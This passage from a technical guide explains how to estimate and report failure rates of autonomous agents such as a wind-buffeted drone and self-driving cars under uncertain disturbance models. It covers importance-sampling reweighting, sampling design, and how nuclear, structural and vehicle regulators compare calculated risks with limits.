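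For the drone, three rare-event estimates can replace a thousand. A parabola in 1/σ², fitted to the logarithm of the failure rate at σ = 0.80, 1 and 1.36, gives the rate to within 1% between those values. Beyond σ = 1.36 the parabola extrapolates, and at 1.74 its rate is about 5% too low. Such values are improbable but contribute much of the predictive rate, so a tester should place at least one setting beyond 1.36.

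*AL-SPCE* (Pires, Moustapha and colleagues, 2025) fits a surface using only one simulator run at each setting. It considers simulators whose inputs are random and whose output varies even when the inputs are fixed. The failure probability at fixed inputs corresponds to p(θ), and its average over the inputs to the predictive rate. The fitted surface models the whole distribution of the output at each setting, which recovers information that joint sampling throws away. The method then adds runs where the fitted model is uncertain and important for the failure probability. The paper reports accurate estimates on a standard reliability problem with added randomness, a simulated epidemic and a wind turbine, with fewer runs than either direct simulation or earlier fitted models.

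The method needs a numerical output, such as the distance by which the drone missed its post. A simulator that reports only success or failure provides much less information for the fit, especially when almost every run succeeds. The final interval must also account for the error of the fitted surface, as the four-queue network showed.

### Why random draws of θ do not give bounds

Engineers sometimes use the outer loop to find the lowest and highest failure rates. The highest rate among posterior draws keeps rising with N, so it is not a bound. For the drone, it is typically about 1.5 to 2 in 100 among 1,000 draws and about 5 in 100 or more among 100,000.

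If θ comes from an interval instead, the highest rate has a limit, but simulation error can push the estimate past it. Suppose a tester draws 1,000 values of σ evenly between 0.80 and 1.36 and runs 10,000 episodes at each. The true maximum is 1.6 in 1,000, but the highest recorded fraction will typically be about 2.4 in 1,000, because it comes from a value of σ whose episodes happened to fail unusually often. The lowest recorded fraction will be zero.

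With many parameters, the highest recorded rate is usually too low instead, as in the random search on the truss. An engineer who needs bounds should therefore replace the random outer loop with an optimiser, then estimate the failure rate again with fresh episodes at the worst θ it finds.

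## Reusing one set of simulations for every parameter value

The double loop runs new simulations at every value of θ, and so does an optimiser searching for the worst value. This is impractical with a slow simulator. At the speed of Warner and colleagues' truck simulator, 2,000 runs at each of a thousand values of θ would take about three years. Most of that work is unnecessary, because the parameters determine how often each disturbance occurs but not how the agent responds to it. A gust that pushes the drone off its post does so whatever σ is. A tester can therefore run the agent on a single batch of disturbances and estimate the failure rate at any θ by reweighting the runs.

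### The reweighting identity

Suppose the tester draws disturbances from a distribution with density q. Multiplying and dividing the integral for the failure rate by q(x) gives

p(θ) = ∫ 1[x causes a failure] · [p(x | θ)/q(x)] · q(x) dx.

Importance sampling uses this identity to estimate the rate at one θ. But θ appears only in the likelihood ratio, so the same runs serve every θ. If the tester draws x₁, …, x_N from q, the estimate is

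p̂(θ) = (1/N) · Σ p(xᵢ | θ)/q(xᵢ), where the sum covers the runs that failed.

This estimate is unbiased for every θ, provided that q can produce every failing disturbance that p(x | θ) can.

For the drone, suppose q is a Gaussian with mean 4 and standard deviation 1, and a simulated gust of 4.2 causes a failure. That failure is given a weight of 0.00015 if σ is 1, 0.0064 if σ is 1.36, and about one millionth if σ is 0.80. Changing σ changes only the weight, so the flight needs to be simulated only once.

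*Optimal Nested Simulation Experiment Design via Likelihood Ratio Method* (Feng and Song, 2020) gives the conditions for reusing simulations across values of θ. The simulator must return the same result for the same x at every θ, every θ must allow the same set of disturbances, and the number of disturbances per run must be fixed. Retuning the controller whenever the estimate of σ changes violates the first condition, because each σ then has a different agent.

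### Means, percentiles and bounds from one batch

The method has five steps:

1. Choose a q that makes failures common and covers all plausible values of θ.
2. Run the agent N times on disturbances from q, and keep the disturbances that caused failures.
3. Draw many values of θ from the posterior, or take them from a bootstrap or an interval.
4. Compute p̂(θ) for each value.
5. Average the results for the predictive failure rate, sort them for percentiles, or take the smallest and largest for bounds.

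Only the second step uses the simulator. With the Gaussian centred on 4, reaching a 10% error takes about 730 runs at σ = 0.80, 450 at σ = 1 and 225 at σ = 1.36. One batch of 10,000 runs therefore estimates the failure rate to within about 3% anywhere in the 90% interval for σ. The plain double loop used 10 million runs and still estimated the median as zero.

A tester who needs only the posterior mean of the failure rate can skip the draws of θ and replace p(x | θ) with the posterior predictive density m(x | D), which is a Student t density for the drone.

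Bounds are also easier to find. *Imprecise Monte Carlo simulation and iterative importance sampling* (2018) minimises the reweighted estimate over the whole set of parameters, so the search needs no new runs. Sharing the runs largely avoids the false extremes that arose when each σ had its own simulation error. The weight of every failing gust now rises steadily with σ over the interval, so the estimated curve rises and peaks at σ = 1.36, as the true curve does.

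Because the estimates for all parameter values use the same simulations, their errors are correlated. An unlucky batch raises or lowers the whole curve of failure rate against θ, and drawing more values of θ doesn't reveal the error. For the drone, a shared error of a few per cent is negligible beside a 90% interval whose ends differ by a factor of 6,000.

### Self-driving tests that ignored parameter error

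Huang and colleagues proposed this method for self-driving cars. An engineer fits a traffic model to recorded data and estimates the crash probability by importance sampling. The engineer then generates perhaps a thousand bootstrap values of the parameters, reweights the original runs for each one, and reports the middle 95% of the results. This requires no further tests of the car. De Gelder and Op den Camp applied the same method to their 63 hours of driving data.

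Huang and colleagues first compared ways of generating the bootstrap values. They fitted an exponential distribution to simulated data and counted how often, in 1,000 repetitions, a nominal 95% interval contained the true parameter. They tried the plain bootstrap, the parametric bootstrap, and two methods that draw parameters from the Gaussian distribution that estimates follow in large samples. One of these two methods takes the Gaussian's spread from a formula, and the other takes it from the data.

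| Observations | Plain bootstrap | Parametric bootstrap | Gaussian, spread from formula | Gaussian, spread from data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 84.7% | 92.2% | 88.3% | 90.2% |
| 20 | 91.4% | 93.1% | 93.3% | 92.0% |
| 100 | 94.1% | 95.1% | 94.3% | 95.2% |

The parametric bootstrap did best with 10 observations, partly because it assumed the correct family. With 100 observations, the differences are within the random error of 1,000 repetitions. These results also apply to a failure rate that always rises or always falls as the parameter increases, because the percentiles of the parameter then correspond exactly to percentiles of the failure rate.

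Huang and colleagues' main test estimated the probability that a standard Gaussian variable exceeds 5, which is 2.9 in 10 million. The engineer does not know the mean or standard deviation and estimates both from data. The researchers repeated the test 10,000 times with three kinds of interval. The first accounted only for simulation error. The second reweighted a single batch of 10,000 importance-sampling runs to 1,000 bootstrap values of the mean and standard deviation. The third used the exact formula for the probability at each bootstrap value, so it had no simulation error.

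| Observations | Coverage, simulation error only | Coverage, reweighted runs | Coverage, exact formula | Average width of reweighted interval, as a multiple of the true probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.8% | 94.3% | 94.3% | 46 |
| 1,000 | 6.3% | 94.4% | 94.5% | 3.1 |
| 10,000 | 19.0% | 94.9% | 95.1% | 0.77 |

Reweighting performed almost as well as the exact formula and avoided the 10 million runs that a double loop with the same settings would have taken. The intervals that ignored parameter error almost always missed the true failure rate. With 10,000 observations and a threshold of 5 standard deviations, the elasticity implies that errors in the two fitted parameters give the failure rate a standard error of about 19%. The interval extended only about 5% either side of the estimate, so it should contain the true rate about one time in five.

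The last column shows that an interval can have good coverage and still be too wide to be useful. With 100 observations, the honest interval was on average 46 times as wide as the probability itself.

Huang and colleagues then applied the method to a self-driving car when another vehicle moves into its lane. They took 12,304 lane changes at about 30 metres per second (108 km/h) from the Safety Pilot Model Deployment driving data and fitted exponential distributions to the inverse of the distance between the vehicles and the inverse of the time to collision. They simulated 100,000 cases from a distribution that made crashes common. Including parameter error raised the upper limit on the crash probability by about half, even though 12,304 observations determine each distribution's one parameter to within about 0.9%. The result assumes that both distributions are exponential.

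### Where the weights fail

Reweighting fails when p(x | θ) puts substantial probability on disturbances that q seldom produces. A few runs then get enormous weights, or the batch lacks the runs that should have gotten them. Huang and colleagues warn that weights can become very large when the fitted parameters are very uncertain, but they see little harm in this because it shows that the traffic model is unreliable anyway. The tester has to notice the problem, though, and a batch without the rare, heavily weighted runs shows no large weights and gives an estimate that is too low.

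In the drone example, if the tester draws gusts from the Gaussian centred on 4 with unit variance, the weights have infinite variance once σ² exceeds 2, because the wider Gaussian has a heavier tail than q. Such values of σ² are improbable, but they contribute almost half of the predictive failure rate.

In this example, most batches would give an accurate estimate even at σ = 1.74, though the usual formula for the standard error would no longer be valid. The strongest gust in a batch of 10,000 is usually just under 8, and at that σ stronger gusts cause only about 1 failure in 3,000. At σ = 3, gusts above about 8 cause about 5% of failures, so the typical estimate would be about 5% too low.

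Long episodes cause a much more serious failure. Suppose that an episode has 1,000 independent Gaussian disturbances and that the tester simulates with σ = 1. To measure the loss from reweighting, testers use the effective sample size, which is the number of direct runs at the target θ that would give the same precision. A common approximation is

effective sample size ≈ N / E[w²],

where w is the likelihood ratio and the average is over q. For one disturbance and a target σ of 1.05, E[w²] is only 1.0053. But the ratios multiply, and 1.0053 to the power of 1,000 is about 200, so 10,000 runs are worth only about 50. If the target σ is 0.95, the loss is about 120-fold.

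A σ fitted to 200 gusts typically has an error of 5%. If the engineer fitted one parameter to n recorded disturbances and each episode contains T disturbances, a typical error in that parameter reduces the effective sample by a factor of about exp(T/n). With T = 1,000 and n = 200, this factor is exp(5), or about 150. Reweighting a batch simulated at the fitted value therefore works well only if the engineer has recorded more disturbances than one episode contains.

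The approximation also ignores whether a run fails, and Feng and Song caution that it can be far off for some outputs. Rare failures are a bad case. Suppose the tester simulates the drone's gusts directly from σ = 1 and reweights to σ = 1.36. The formula suggests that 10,000 runs are worth about 5,300. For the failure rate they are worth about 70, because a simulator set to σ = 1 almost never produces the gusts that matter. A better measure uses only the failing runs:

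(sum of their weights)² / (sum of their squared weights).

This number is also unreliable when q misses the heavy runs altogether. At σ = 1.74, a typical batch from the Gaussian centred on 4 would score well even though the true variance is infinite. The tester should therefore also check the variance formula, if one exists, before trusting the score.

### Choosing a sampling distribution that serves every θ

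The simplest remedy is a wider q. When q has standard deviation s, the drone's weights have finite variance if σ² is less than 2s². The table gives the number of runs needed for a 10% error.

| True σ | q centred on 4, s = 1 | q centred on 4, s = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 730 | 1,560 |
| 1.00 | 450 | 990 |
| 1.36 | 225 | 530 |
| 1.74 | infinite variance | 320 |

Doubling s roughly doubles the number of runs needed for values of σ in the middle of the posterior, but it makes the variance finite for every σ up to 2.83. The posterior probability of a larger σ is less than one in a million.

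A tester who fits q to observed failures is likely to make the opposite mistake. At σ = 1, the gusts that cause failure have a mean of 4.23 and a standard deviation of 0.22. If q is a Gaussian with those values, its weights have infinite variance even at σ = 1. In a reliability example where Beh and Morio estimated the covariance matrix of the inputs that cause failure, the Gaussian fitted to those inputs also had an infinite expected error. Even the best Gaussian had 2.2 to 3.6 times the squared error of the best possible density, and mixtures of two Gaussians removed much of the excess error.

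Another remedy is to sample from a mixture of the models the tester wants to evaluate. The tester draws M values of θ from the posterior, simulates each episode from one of them, and divides by the density of the whole mixture:

w = p(x | θ) / [(1/M) · Σ p(x | θⱼ)].

The mixture contains p(x | θ) with a share of 1/M, so no weight can exceed M. For rare failures, the estimate is never noticeably worse than if each θ had its own share of the runs, and it is much better when neighbouring values of θ produce similar disturbances. This also holds for long episodes, provided each episode keeps one θ throughout. *Optimality in importance sampling* (2025) recommends drawing a fixed number of runs from each component and using the full mixture in the denominator, which gives the lowest variance.

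The mixture alone does not make failures common, so the tester should replace each component with a distribution that produces failures more often at that θ. The components need not have equal shares. *Optimal mixture weights in multiple importance sampling* (2014) proves that the variance is a convex function of the shares, so an optimiser cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. The tester can estimate the best shares from the samples themselves.

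Beh and Morio also derive the best single density for estimating several quantities at once. If the quantities are the failure rates at θ₁, …, θ_M and their relative errors matter equally, their formula gives

q(x) ∝ 1[x causes a failure] · √( Σ [p(x | θₖ)/p(θₖ)]² ).

Dividing by p(θₖ) stops the values of θ with high failure rates from taking all the runs. The formula contains the unknown rates, so the tester first needs a pilot batch to estimate them. In tests that estimated histograms, 2,000 pilot draws were enough to bring the target density's error within 0.15% of the lowest possible. Drawing from that density was harder, and approximating it with one Gaussian per histogram cell made the error 1.3 to 1.9 times as large. The tester can also use the pilot batch to estimate the lowest error that any density could achieve, which shows when further tuning is pointless.

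*Imprecise Monte Carlo simulation and iterative importance sampling* notes that in general no single sampling distribution q guarantees a good effective sample size over a whole set of parameters. The tester must run new simulations for the parameter values where the effective sample size is too low.

For long episodes, it can help to compute the weights from a summary of the disturbances instead of from every disturbance. Whether the drone drifts off its post depends only on the sum of the 100 gusts, which is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 10σ. The tester can therefore use the likelihood ratio of the sum instead of the product of 100 ratios, and the weights have the same distribution as they would for a single gust. Such a simple summary is rarely available for a black-box agent.

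### Deciding where to simulate

Feng and Song decide in advance how many simulations to run at each of M values of θ, so that the estimate at each value is as precise as N direct runs would make it. A run at one value can also count towards the estimates at the others, in proportion to its effective sample size there. It gets zero weight if the likelihood ratio between the two values has infinite variance. Minimising the total number of runs is then a linear programme, which a computer solves quickly. For common families such as the Gaussian, formulas give the necessary quantities before any simulations.

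Their example comes from finance but has the same structure as a failure-rate problem. The unknown is a share price in three months' time, and the simulation estimates the value of a pair of options at that price. They considered 1,000 possible prices and wanted the precision that 1,000 runs at each price would give. The double loop would need a million runs, while their design needed 2,148. Those runs were at four prices near the ends of the range, two at about 71 dollars and two at about 141 dollars, and were enough to estimate the value at every price between.

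The savings grew with the size of the problem, but the design was less precise than the full double loop. With 512 prices, the design used about 250 times fewer runs, and its squared error for the 99th percentile was 4 times as large. With 4,096 prices, it used about 1,760 times fewer runs, and its squared error was almost 9 times as large. Part of this extra error arises because the pooled estimates share runs. A double loop restricted to the same small budget as the design had 32 times the design's squared error with 512 prices and 112 times with 4,096.

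By the same reasoning, it is better to simulate the drone at large values of σ. Runs at σ = 1.36 can be reused for any σ up to 1.92, but runs at σ = 0.80 only for σ up to 1.13.

### When new data keep arriving

An engineer who keeps recording gusts has a new posterior after each one. *The effect of prior probabilities on quantification and propagation of imprecise probabilities* (2017) considers this situation for a set of candidate models whose mixture serves as q. When new data change the set, the old mixture is no longer the best choice, and the estimates may become unstable. Simulating again from the new mixture after every change would fix this but take too much computation.

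Liu and Zhou (2019), in *Online Quantification of Input Model Uncertainty by Two-Layer Importance Sampling*, reuse old work in both loops. In the inner loop, they reweight every simulated run to every θ, as above. In the outer loop, they keep the values of θ drawn from earlier posteriors and weight each one by how well it predicts the data that have arrived since:

weight of θ ∝ p(newest observations | θ).

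At each stage, the tester adds a new draw of θ from the current posterior to the earlier draws. If data arrive too fast for any new simulations, the tester does all the runs at the start. If there is time for a few new runs, the tester does them at the newest values of θ.

The outer weights depend on how surprising the new data are. Suppose the drone's engineer has 1,000 draws of σ from the posterior after 20 gusts. If the next gust has strength 1, the old draws are worth about 999 draws from the updated posterior. If it has strength 3, they are worth about 460.

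Liu and Zhou tested the method on a newspaper seller who must estimate profit from daily sales, with one new observation at each of 200 stages. At each stage they drew 30 parameter values and ran 10 simulations at each value. The results were about as accurate as those of a method that reused only the outer draws and ran 300 simulations at each value, 30 times as many. In the first few stages, however, the method was the least accurate of those tested, because the posterior was so wide that the parameter values had too little in common for reweighting to work. Liu and Zhou therefore recommend simulating without inner reweighting at first, which they did for five stages in their test.

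Reusing simulations from more stages helped only up to a point. At stage 200, reusing the last 100 stages gave a squared error of 0.040 × 10⁻³ for the lower limit and took 5.2 seconds, compared with 0.064 × 10⁻³ and 8.9 seconds for all 200. Early posteriors are too different from the current one to be of much use.

They also warn against using their inner reweighting to estimate an average over θ, because the shared runs make the errors add up instead of cancelling. They weight each run by dividing by its density under the one θ that produced it. If the denominator were the density under the full mixture, each run's weights would average exactly 1 over the values of θ in the mixture, and the estimated mean failure rate would be the fraction of runs that failed.

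### Parameters that change the agent's surroundings

Reweighting does not apply when θ changes what happens after a given disturbance. *Safety filtering of robotic manipulation under environment uncertainty* (Johansson, Lindmark and colleagues, 2025) studies two robot arms that pass a box to each other without knowing its mass or how slippery it is. The same movement may hold a light box but drop a heavy one, so a likelihood ratio cannot convert a run with one box into a run with the other.

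Johansson and colleagues reduced the computation by simulating the whole movement only once, with typical values. They then found the two moments with the smallest safety margins and recomputed only those time steps for a grid of 2,304 combinations of mass and friction. With wide uncertainty, the risk score for overloading a motor was 0.78, above their limit of 0.75. With a narrower distribution, meant to imitate what the robot might learn by testing the box, both scores were below 0.37. The method depends on the typical values being roughly right, because a very different mass may change the movement and when the dangerous moments occur.

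In *Unified Framework for Hybrid Aleatory and Epistemic Uncertainty Propagation*, Luo, Lyu and colleagues (2025) vary the unknown parameters within a single batch of runs, giving each parameter an artificial distribution that serves only to spread the runs over that parameter's range. They use the runs to calculate the joint density of the parameters and the output, then divide it by the artificial density to get the distribution of the output at each parameter value. The artificial distribution cancels out in this division, so it does not act as a prior.

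For a ten-storey structural model in an earthquake whose dominant frequency was uncertain, results from 2,000 runs agreed satisfactorily with those from a double loop of 201 frequencies and 10,000 runs each, which took about 1,000 times as many runs. In a simulated crash test, the unknowns were the mass and speed of the object that struck a metal tube. Reweighting could not have handled these unknowns. Bounds from 200 runs enclosed those from a check that used 2,000 runs at the extreme values.

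Luo and colleagues report that the method works efficiently with one or two unknown parameters, but that handling more is still a challenge. They also report that it needs refinement to capture the tails, which rare-event estimates depend on. An engineer estimating a failure rate of 3 in 100,000 would therefore still have to combine it with a method that searches for failures.

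## How to report a failure rate when the disturbance model is uncertain

The 20 recorded gusts are consistent with several failure rates for the same drone. The plug-in estimate and the 95th percentile differ by a factor of 50, although both calculations are correct, because the plug-in estimate treats the fitted gust parameters as exact and the 95th percentile accounts for uncertainty in them. Rates in the table are per 100,000 episodes.

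| Number | Rate | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Plug-in estimate | 3.2 | How often would the drone fail if the wind were exactly as fitted? |
| Median | 4.2 | Which rate is the true one equally likely to be above or below? |
| Mean (predictive rate) | 35 | How likely is a failure in the next episode? |
| 95th percentile | 160 | Which limit can the engineer be 95% sure that the drone meets? |
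| Bounds for σ from 0.80 to 1.36 | 0.027 to 160 | What are the best and worst cases if σ lies in this range? |

The 95th percentile and the upper bound are equal here because both use the same upper value of σ. With several unknown parameters, they would usually differ.

Whether the drone passes a test can depend on which number the test uses. Suppose a regulator allows one failure in 1,000 episodes. The mean is about a third of that limit, so the drone passes a test based on the mean. The posterior probability that the true rate meets the limit is 92%, so the drone passes a test that requires 90% assurance but fails one that requires 95%.

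### Comparing two agents

Suppose an operator can also buy a heavy drone that no gust can move, but whose motor stalls in 10 of every 100,000 episodes regardless of the wind. Long bench tests have measured that rate precisely, so all summaries of the drone's failure rate, such as the mean and the 95th percentile, are equal.

| Summary, per 100,000 episodes | Light drone | Heavy drone | Apparently safer |
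|---|---|---|---|
| Plug-in estimate | 3.2 | 10 | Light |
| Median | 4.2 | 10 | Light |
| Mean | 35 | 10 | Heavy |
| 95th percentile | 160 | 10 | Heavy |

The light drone is probably safer, since its failure rate has a 63% probability of being below 10 in 100,000. Yet the operator should expect 3.5 times as many failures from it, because its rate could be far above that but at most 10 below it. The heavy drone is the better choice for an operator who wants the fewest expected failures.

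The ranking of two agents is much more certain when the same unknown parameter affects both. The original controller fails when a gust exceeds 4, and a new version fails only above 4.2. The new version's mean failure rate is 22 in 100,000, with a 90% interval from 0.007 to 99. That interval overlaps almost completely with the original's, which runs from 0.027 to 160, so the two reports seem not to settle which controller fails less often.

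Both controllers face the same wind, and the new one fails less often at every σ. The original fails 3.8 times as often at the lower end of the interval for σ and 1.6 times as often at the upper end. The engineer can therefore be certain, within the model, that the new version is safer, even though neither failure rate is well known. Drawing a separate σ for each controller would wrongly give only a 59% probability that the new version is safer. To compare two controllers, engineers should calculate the difference or ratio of their failure rates at each θ and report its distribution.

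### Mean, distribution or bounds

The best argument for reporting only the mean is that it is enough for decisions where the harm is proportional to the number of failures. Means can also be added across causes of failure. If gusts and motor faults cause separate failures, and both are rare, the total expected rate is the sum of the two means, but the 95th percentile of the total is generally not the sum of the two 95th percentiles.

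Ignorance also affects the mean, as the rise from 3.2 to 35 shows, but a reader who sees only the 35 can't tell how much of it comes from ignorance. A drone whose rate is known to be exactly 35 in 100,000 has the same mean, but more wind data could not improve its estimate. Improbable parameter values can also dominate the mean. For a lognormal distribution whose 95th percentile is more than about 220 times its median, the mean exceeds the 95th percentile.

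Reporting the whole distribution lets each reader calculate the summary that fits their decision. It also shows whether more data might help. *Sequential Bayesian optimal experimental design for structural reliability analysis* notes that engineers are typically interested in upper percentiles of the uncertain failure probability, since these indicate whether the uncertainty from limited knowledge is under control. However, a distribution can look more authoritative than the evidence justifies. With 20 gusts, the choice of prior moves the drone's median by a factor of up to 13, and no percentile accounts for the possibility that the distribution family is wrong. When two agents share an unknown parameter, readers also cannot determine how the agents compare from two separate distributions.

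Bounds on the failure rate suit an engineer who knows the range of the parameters but has no basis for a prior. They are enough when every failure rate within them is below the required maximum, but they don't show whether the worst case is plausible. Readers can also be misled if they take the bounds as absolute, since a true σ above 1.36 would put the drone's failure rate above the reported worst case.

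For a failure rate based on few data, it is sensible to report at least the mean and an interval. An engineer who must show that a system meets a limit should also report the probability that it does.

### How nuclear regulators compare a mean with a limit

The US nuclear regulator chose the mean. The NRC's *RG 1.174* guides operators who want to change the conditions of a reactor's licence. They estimate how much the change would raise the core damage frequency, which is the expected number of accidents per year that damage the reactor core. The NRC treats three ranges differently:

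- An increase below 1 in a million per reactor-year is acceptable for consideration without a calculation of the plant's total frequency, unless there are signs that the total is well above 1 in 10,000.
- An increase between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000 requires evidence that the total is below 1 in 10,000.
- The NRC would not normally consider a larger increase.

The limits for a large early release of radioactive material are ten times lower. These limits apply to the means of the distributions that result when analysts carry the parameter uncertainties through the risk model. The NRC considers this adequate for parameter uncertainty but treats the choice of model separately. Operators must show that reasonable alternative assumptions would not significantly change the result, usually by repeating the calculation with those assumptions. An alternative counts as reasonable if experts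 broadly accept it and its technical basis is at least as sound as that of the original.

Repeating the drone calculation with a Student t distribution would raise the estimated failure rate to about 180 in 100,000. If the limit were 100 in 100,000, the mean of 35 in 100,000 would meet it, but the Student t estimate would not. The engineer would then need evidence about the tail of the wind distribution.

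The NRC also deliberately leaves the boundaries between its ranges imprecise. It reviews results near a boundary in more detail, while results far below the limit need no uncertainty analysis. The limits therefore guide the decision, which also depends on engineering judgements, such as whether enough independent safety barriers remain.

Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues (2017), in *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking*, explain why the NRC uses means. The NRC wrote its safety goals to be compared with means, and a mean depends on the whole distribution, so it reflects some of the uncertainty. They acknowledge that no single number conveys everything in a distribution. They also cite a 1997 NRC staff paper that puts the means in typical nuclear risk studies at about the 70th to 80th percentile. The drone's mean, at the 81st percentile,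 is just above this range. For a lognormal distribution, a mean in this range implies a 95th percentile about 6 to 16 times the median.

In the simplest class of analysis that Drouin and colleagues describe, analysts may give a point estimate and only a rough range. They call this problematic when the rule requires a mean. The drone's point estimate is 11 times too low to use as the mean.

Other nuclear rules require more than the mean. A US rule on radioactive waste disposal, reproduced by the compliance publisher J. J. Keller (2025), requires applicants to document probability distributions for the uncertain parameters, sample from their entire range, and produce a range of estimated radiation doses and groundwater contamination. New US licensing rules for reactors, known as Part 53, took effect in April 2026. According to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors*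 (2026), applicants must use comprehensive risk metrics to show an appropriate level of safety for most of the accidents they analyse.

### How structural engineers read a calculated probability

Structural engineers also compare calculated failure probabilities with limits, but they seldom expect observed failure frequencies to match the calculated values. Vrouwenvelder and colleagues report that engineers often call these probabilities "nominal" or "notional" to emphasise that they are conditional on a model and the available observations. On this view, the calculation serves to keep decisions consistent with the evidence.

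In *Annex D* of its model code, the Joint Committee on Structural Safety (JCSS) treats probabilities as degrees of belief. It claims only that careful analyses will be correct on average over many decisions, provided that their judgements are not systematically optimistic or pessimistic. The committee also considers a purely formal interpretation, in which the numbers have no meaning beyond their use in design. Under that interpretation, a code with larger assumed standard deviations and a correspondingly higher permitted failure probability would be equivalent to the original. The committee finds this hard to maintain because engineers also want to update the distributions with new data and use them to choose between designs.

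According to the annex, its calculations leave out gross errors, which are a main reason why calculated probabilities differ from actual failure frequencies. They also mostly ignore uncertainty about the distribution family, because reducing it would take an unrealistic amount of data. Results can be very sensitive to the choice of family, so the committee standardises the families. This makes failure probabilities comparable between structures but does not make them accurate.

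Standard disturbance models could do the same for autonomous agents. If every drone maker used the same wind distribution, regulators could rank the drones fairly, but all the failure rates might be wrong in the same direction. A report should therefore state whether its failure rate is meant to predict how often the agent will fail or to compare designs.

### What the new rules for automated driving ask

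The United Nations adopted its first global rules for fully autonomous vehicles on 24 June 2026, and they take effect in January 2027 (The Straits Times, *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN*, 2026). Manufacturers must show that their systems pose no unreasonable risk. Test environments, including virtual ones, must meet strict credibility criteria (UN News, 2026). Manufacturers must also monitor and report how their vehicles perform on the road.

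Unlike the NRC's numerical limits, the UNECE's rules on automated driving rely more on safety management, a safety case (a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence) and monitoring in service than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. The co-chair of the group that drafted the rules described them this way in March 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation. The law firm Sidley says that the draft required simulation tools to be credible and well enough understood that regulators could rely on their results and limitations. The January draft's standard of safety was a "competent and careful human driver", according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*.

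This approach seems to leave manufacturers to choose whether to report a mean, a percentile or a bound, and to justify that choice in the safety case. A regulator reviewing a simulated crash rate could still ask for the data behind the traffic model, the uncertainty in its parameters and how the rate changes under another distribution family. Without this information, the comparison with a careful human driver could depend on an unstated choice of summary, as it did for the two drones.

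### Popov's criticism of a single accident rate

Road testing does not need a disturbance model because real traffic supplies the disturbances. Engineers count miles and accidents and update a distribution over the probability of an accident per mile. Popov (2025), in *Why Black-Box Bayesian Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles is Problematic*, objects that this assumes every mile is equally risky. A car might be tested mostly on quiet motorways and then used in city traffic. Popov therefore gives each driving condition its own accident rate and share of the miles, with a separate distribution for each rate and a Dirichlet distribution for the shares.

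His invented example has five driving conditions. The worst has an expected accident rate of 6.6 per 1,000 miles and an expected share of 10%. Five test cars then drive a total of 500 miles without an accident, including 127 miles in the worst condition. The table gives the probability that the overall accident rate is at most 2 per 1,000 miles.

| Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|
| Before the test | 41% |
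| After the test, one rate for all miles | 56% |
| After the test, conservative Bayesian inference | 54% |
| After the test, a separate rate for each condition | 36% |

With separate rates, the car's overall expected accident rate rises from 2.29 to 2.45 per 1,000 miles after 500 miles without an accident. The expected rate in the worst condition falls from 6.6 to 4.7 per 1,000 miles, but that condition's expected share of future driving rises from 10% to 23%, which more than offsets the fall.

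This result depends on treating the test miles as evidence about where customers will drive. If the shares had stayed at their original values, the same miles would have lowered the expected rate to 1.95. Test managers often choose difficult roads deliberately, and in Popov's example the five cars drove between 7 and 45 miles each in the worst condition. Records of customers' trips would be a better source for the shares. This reply addresses only the surprising numbers, not the objection that a single rate does not apply to a different mix of conditions.

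Popov also assumes that the rates in different conditions are independent, so safe driving in the rain is no evidence about driving in the dark. He admits that this may be difficult to justify, because one software fault can cause accidents in several conditions. The single-rate model instead assumes that a mile in any condition is equally good evidence about all of them. The truth is probably somewhere between the two. Popov also concedes that the average mix of conditions may be stable for a large fleet, which would make a single rate easier to defend, but he doubts that it is stable early in deployment.

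Popov repeats the example with two accidents, but prints the same probabilities for the single-rate model as with no accidents. This looks like an error, because two accidents in 500 miles should make the car look less safe, so the comparison without accidents is more reliable.

Conservative Bayesian inference lets an assessor avoid choosing a full prior. The assessor states only some constraints on the prior, and the method finds the most cautious conclusion that any prior within those constraints allows (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022, *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*). This guarantee covers the choice of prior for a single rate, but not the assumption that a single rate exists. Popov's example therefore does not refute the guarantee, but it does show that a "conservative" conclusion may not be cautious under a different model.

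Bishop and colleagues also show how much the prior matters. Human drivers in the United States cause about one death per 100 million miles. With classical statistics, showing with 95% confidence that an autonomous car meets this target would take 275 million miles without a death. With Bishop and colleagues' approach, 69 million would be enough if the assessor was already 90% confident that the car was a hundred times safer than the target.

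They therefore recommend a more modest claim, such as a 90% probability that a fleet will have no accidents in the next year. As the fleet drives safely, the claim can cover more miles and the fleet can grow. Their calculation assumes the same accident probability on every trip, so Popov's objection applies if the growing fleet moves into harder conditions.

The same problem arises in simulation. Suppose the drone flies 90% of its episodes in calm weather, with σ = 0.80, and 10% in storms, with σ = 2.06. The average squared gust is still 1, so an engineer who fitted one Gaussian to a long record would again calculate 3.2 failures in 100,000. The actual rate would be about 260 in 100,000, and storms would cause almost all of the failures. Separate rates for calm and stormy weather, unlike a single overall rate, would also let the engineer calculate the failure rate at a site with storms 30%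 of the time, which is about 780 in 100,000.

### Whether to gather data or run simulations

An engineer with time or money to spend can rank the sources of error by their share of the variance. Suppose the light drone fails when the sum of a gust and a sensor error exceeds 4. The fitted variance is 0.8 for the gusts, from 200 recordings, and 0.2 for the sensor errors, from 50 recordings. The total variance is 1, so the plug-in estimate is still 3.2 in 100,000. The engineer has also estimated this rate with a million plain simulated episodes.

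The elasticity of the failure rate is 13.5 with respect to the standard deviation of the gusts and 3.4 with respect to that of the sensor errors. The formula η²/(2n) then gives each parameter's contribution to the squared relative error:

| Source of error | Squared relative error | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Gusts (200 recordings) | 0.457 | 76% |
| Sensor errors (50 recordings) | 0.114 | 19% |
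| Simulation (1 million episodes) | 0.032 | 5% |

A second million episodes would reduce the total by 0.016, about as much as recording seven more gusts would. The extra simulation is therefore worthwhile only if it takes less effort than recording those gusts.

Which data to collect depends on how much each new recording would reduce the error, as well as on each source's share of it. The gusts account for four times as much error as the sensor, but one more recording of either kind would reduce the error by about 0.0023, because there are fewer sensor recordings so far and each new one adds more. The engineer should start with whichever kind is cheaper to collect. For a batch of 50 recordings, the gusts are the better choice, since they would reduce the error by 0.091, compared with 0.057 for the sensor.

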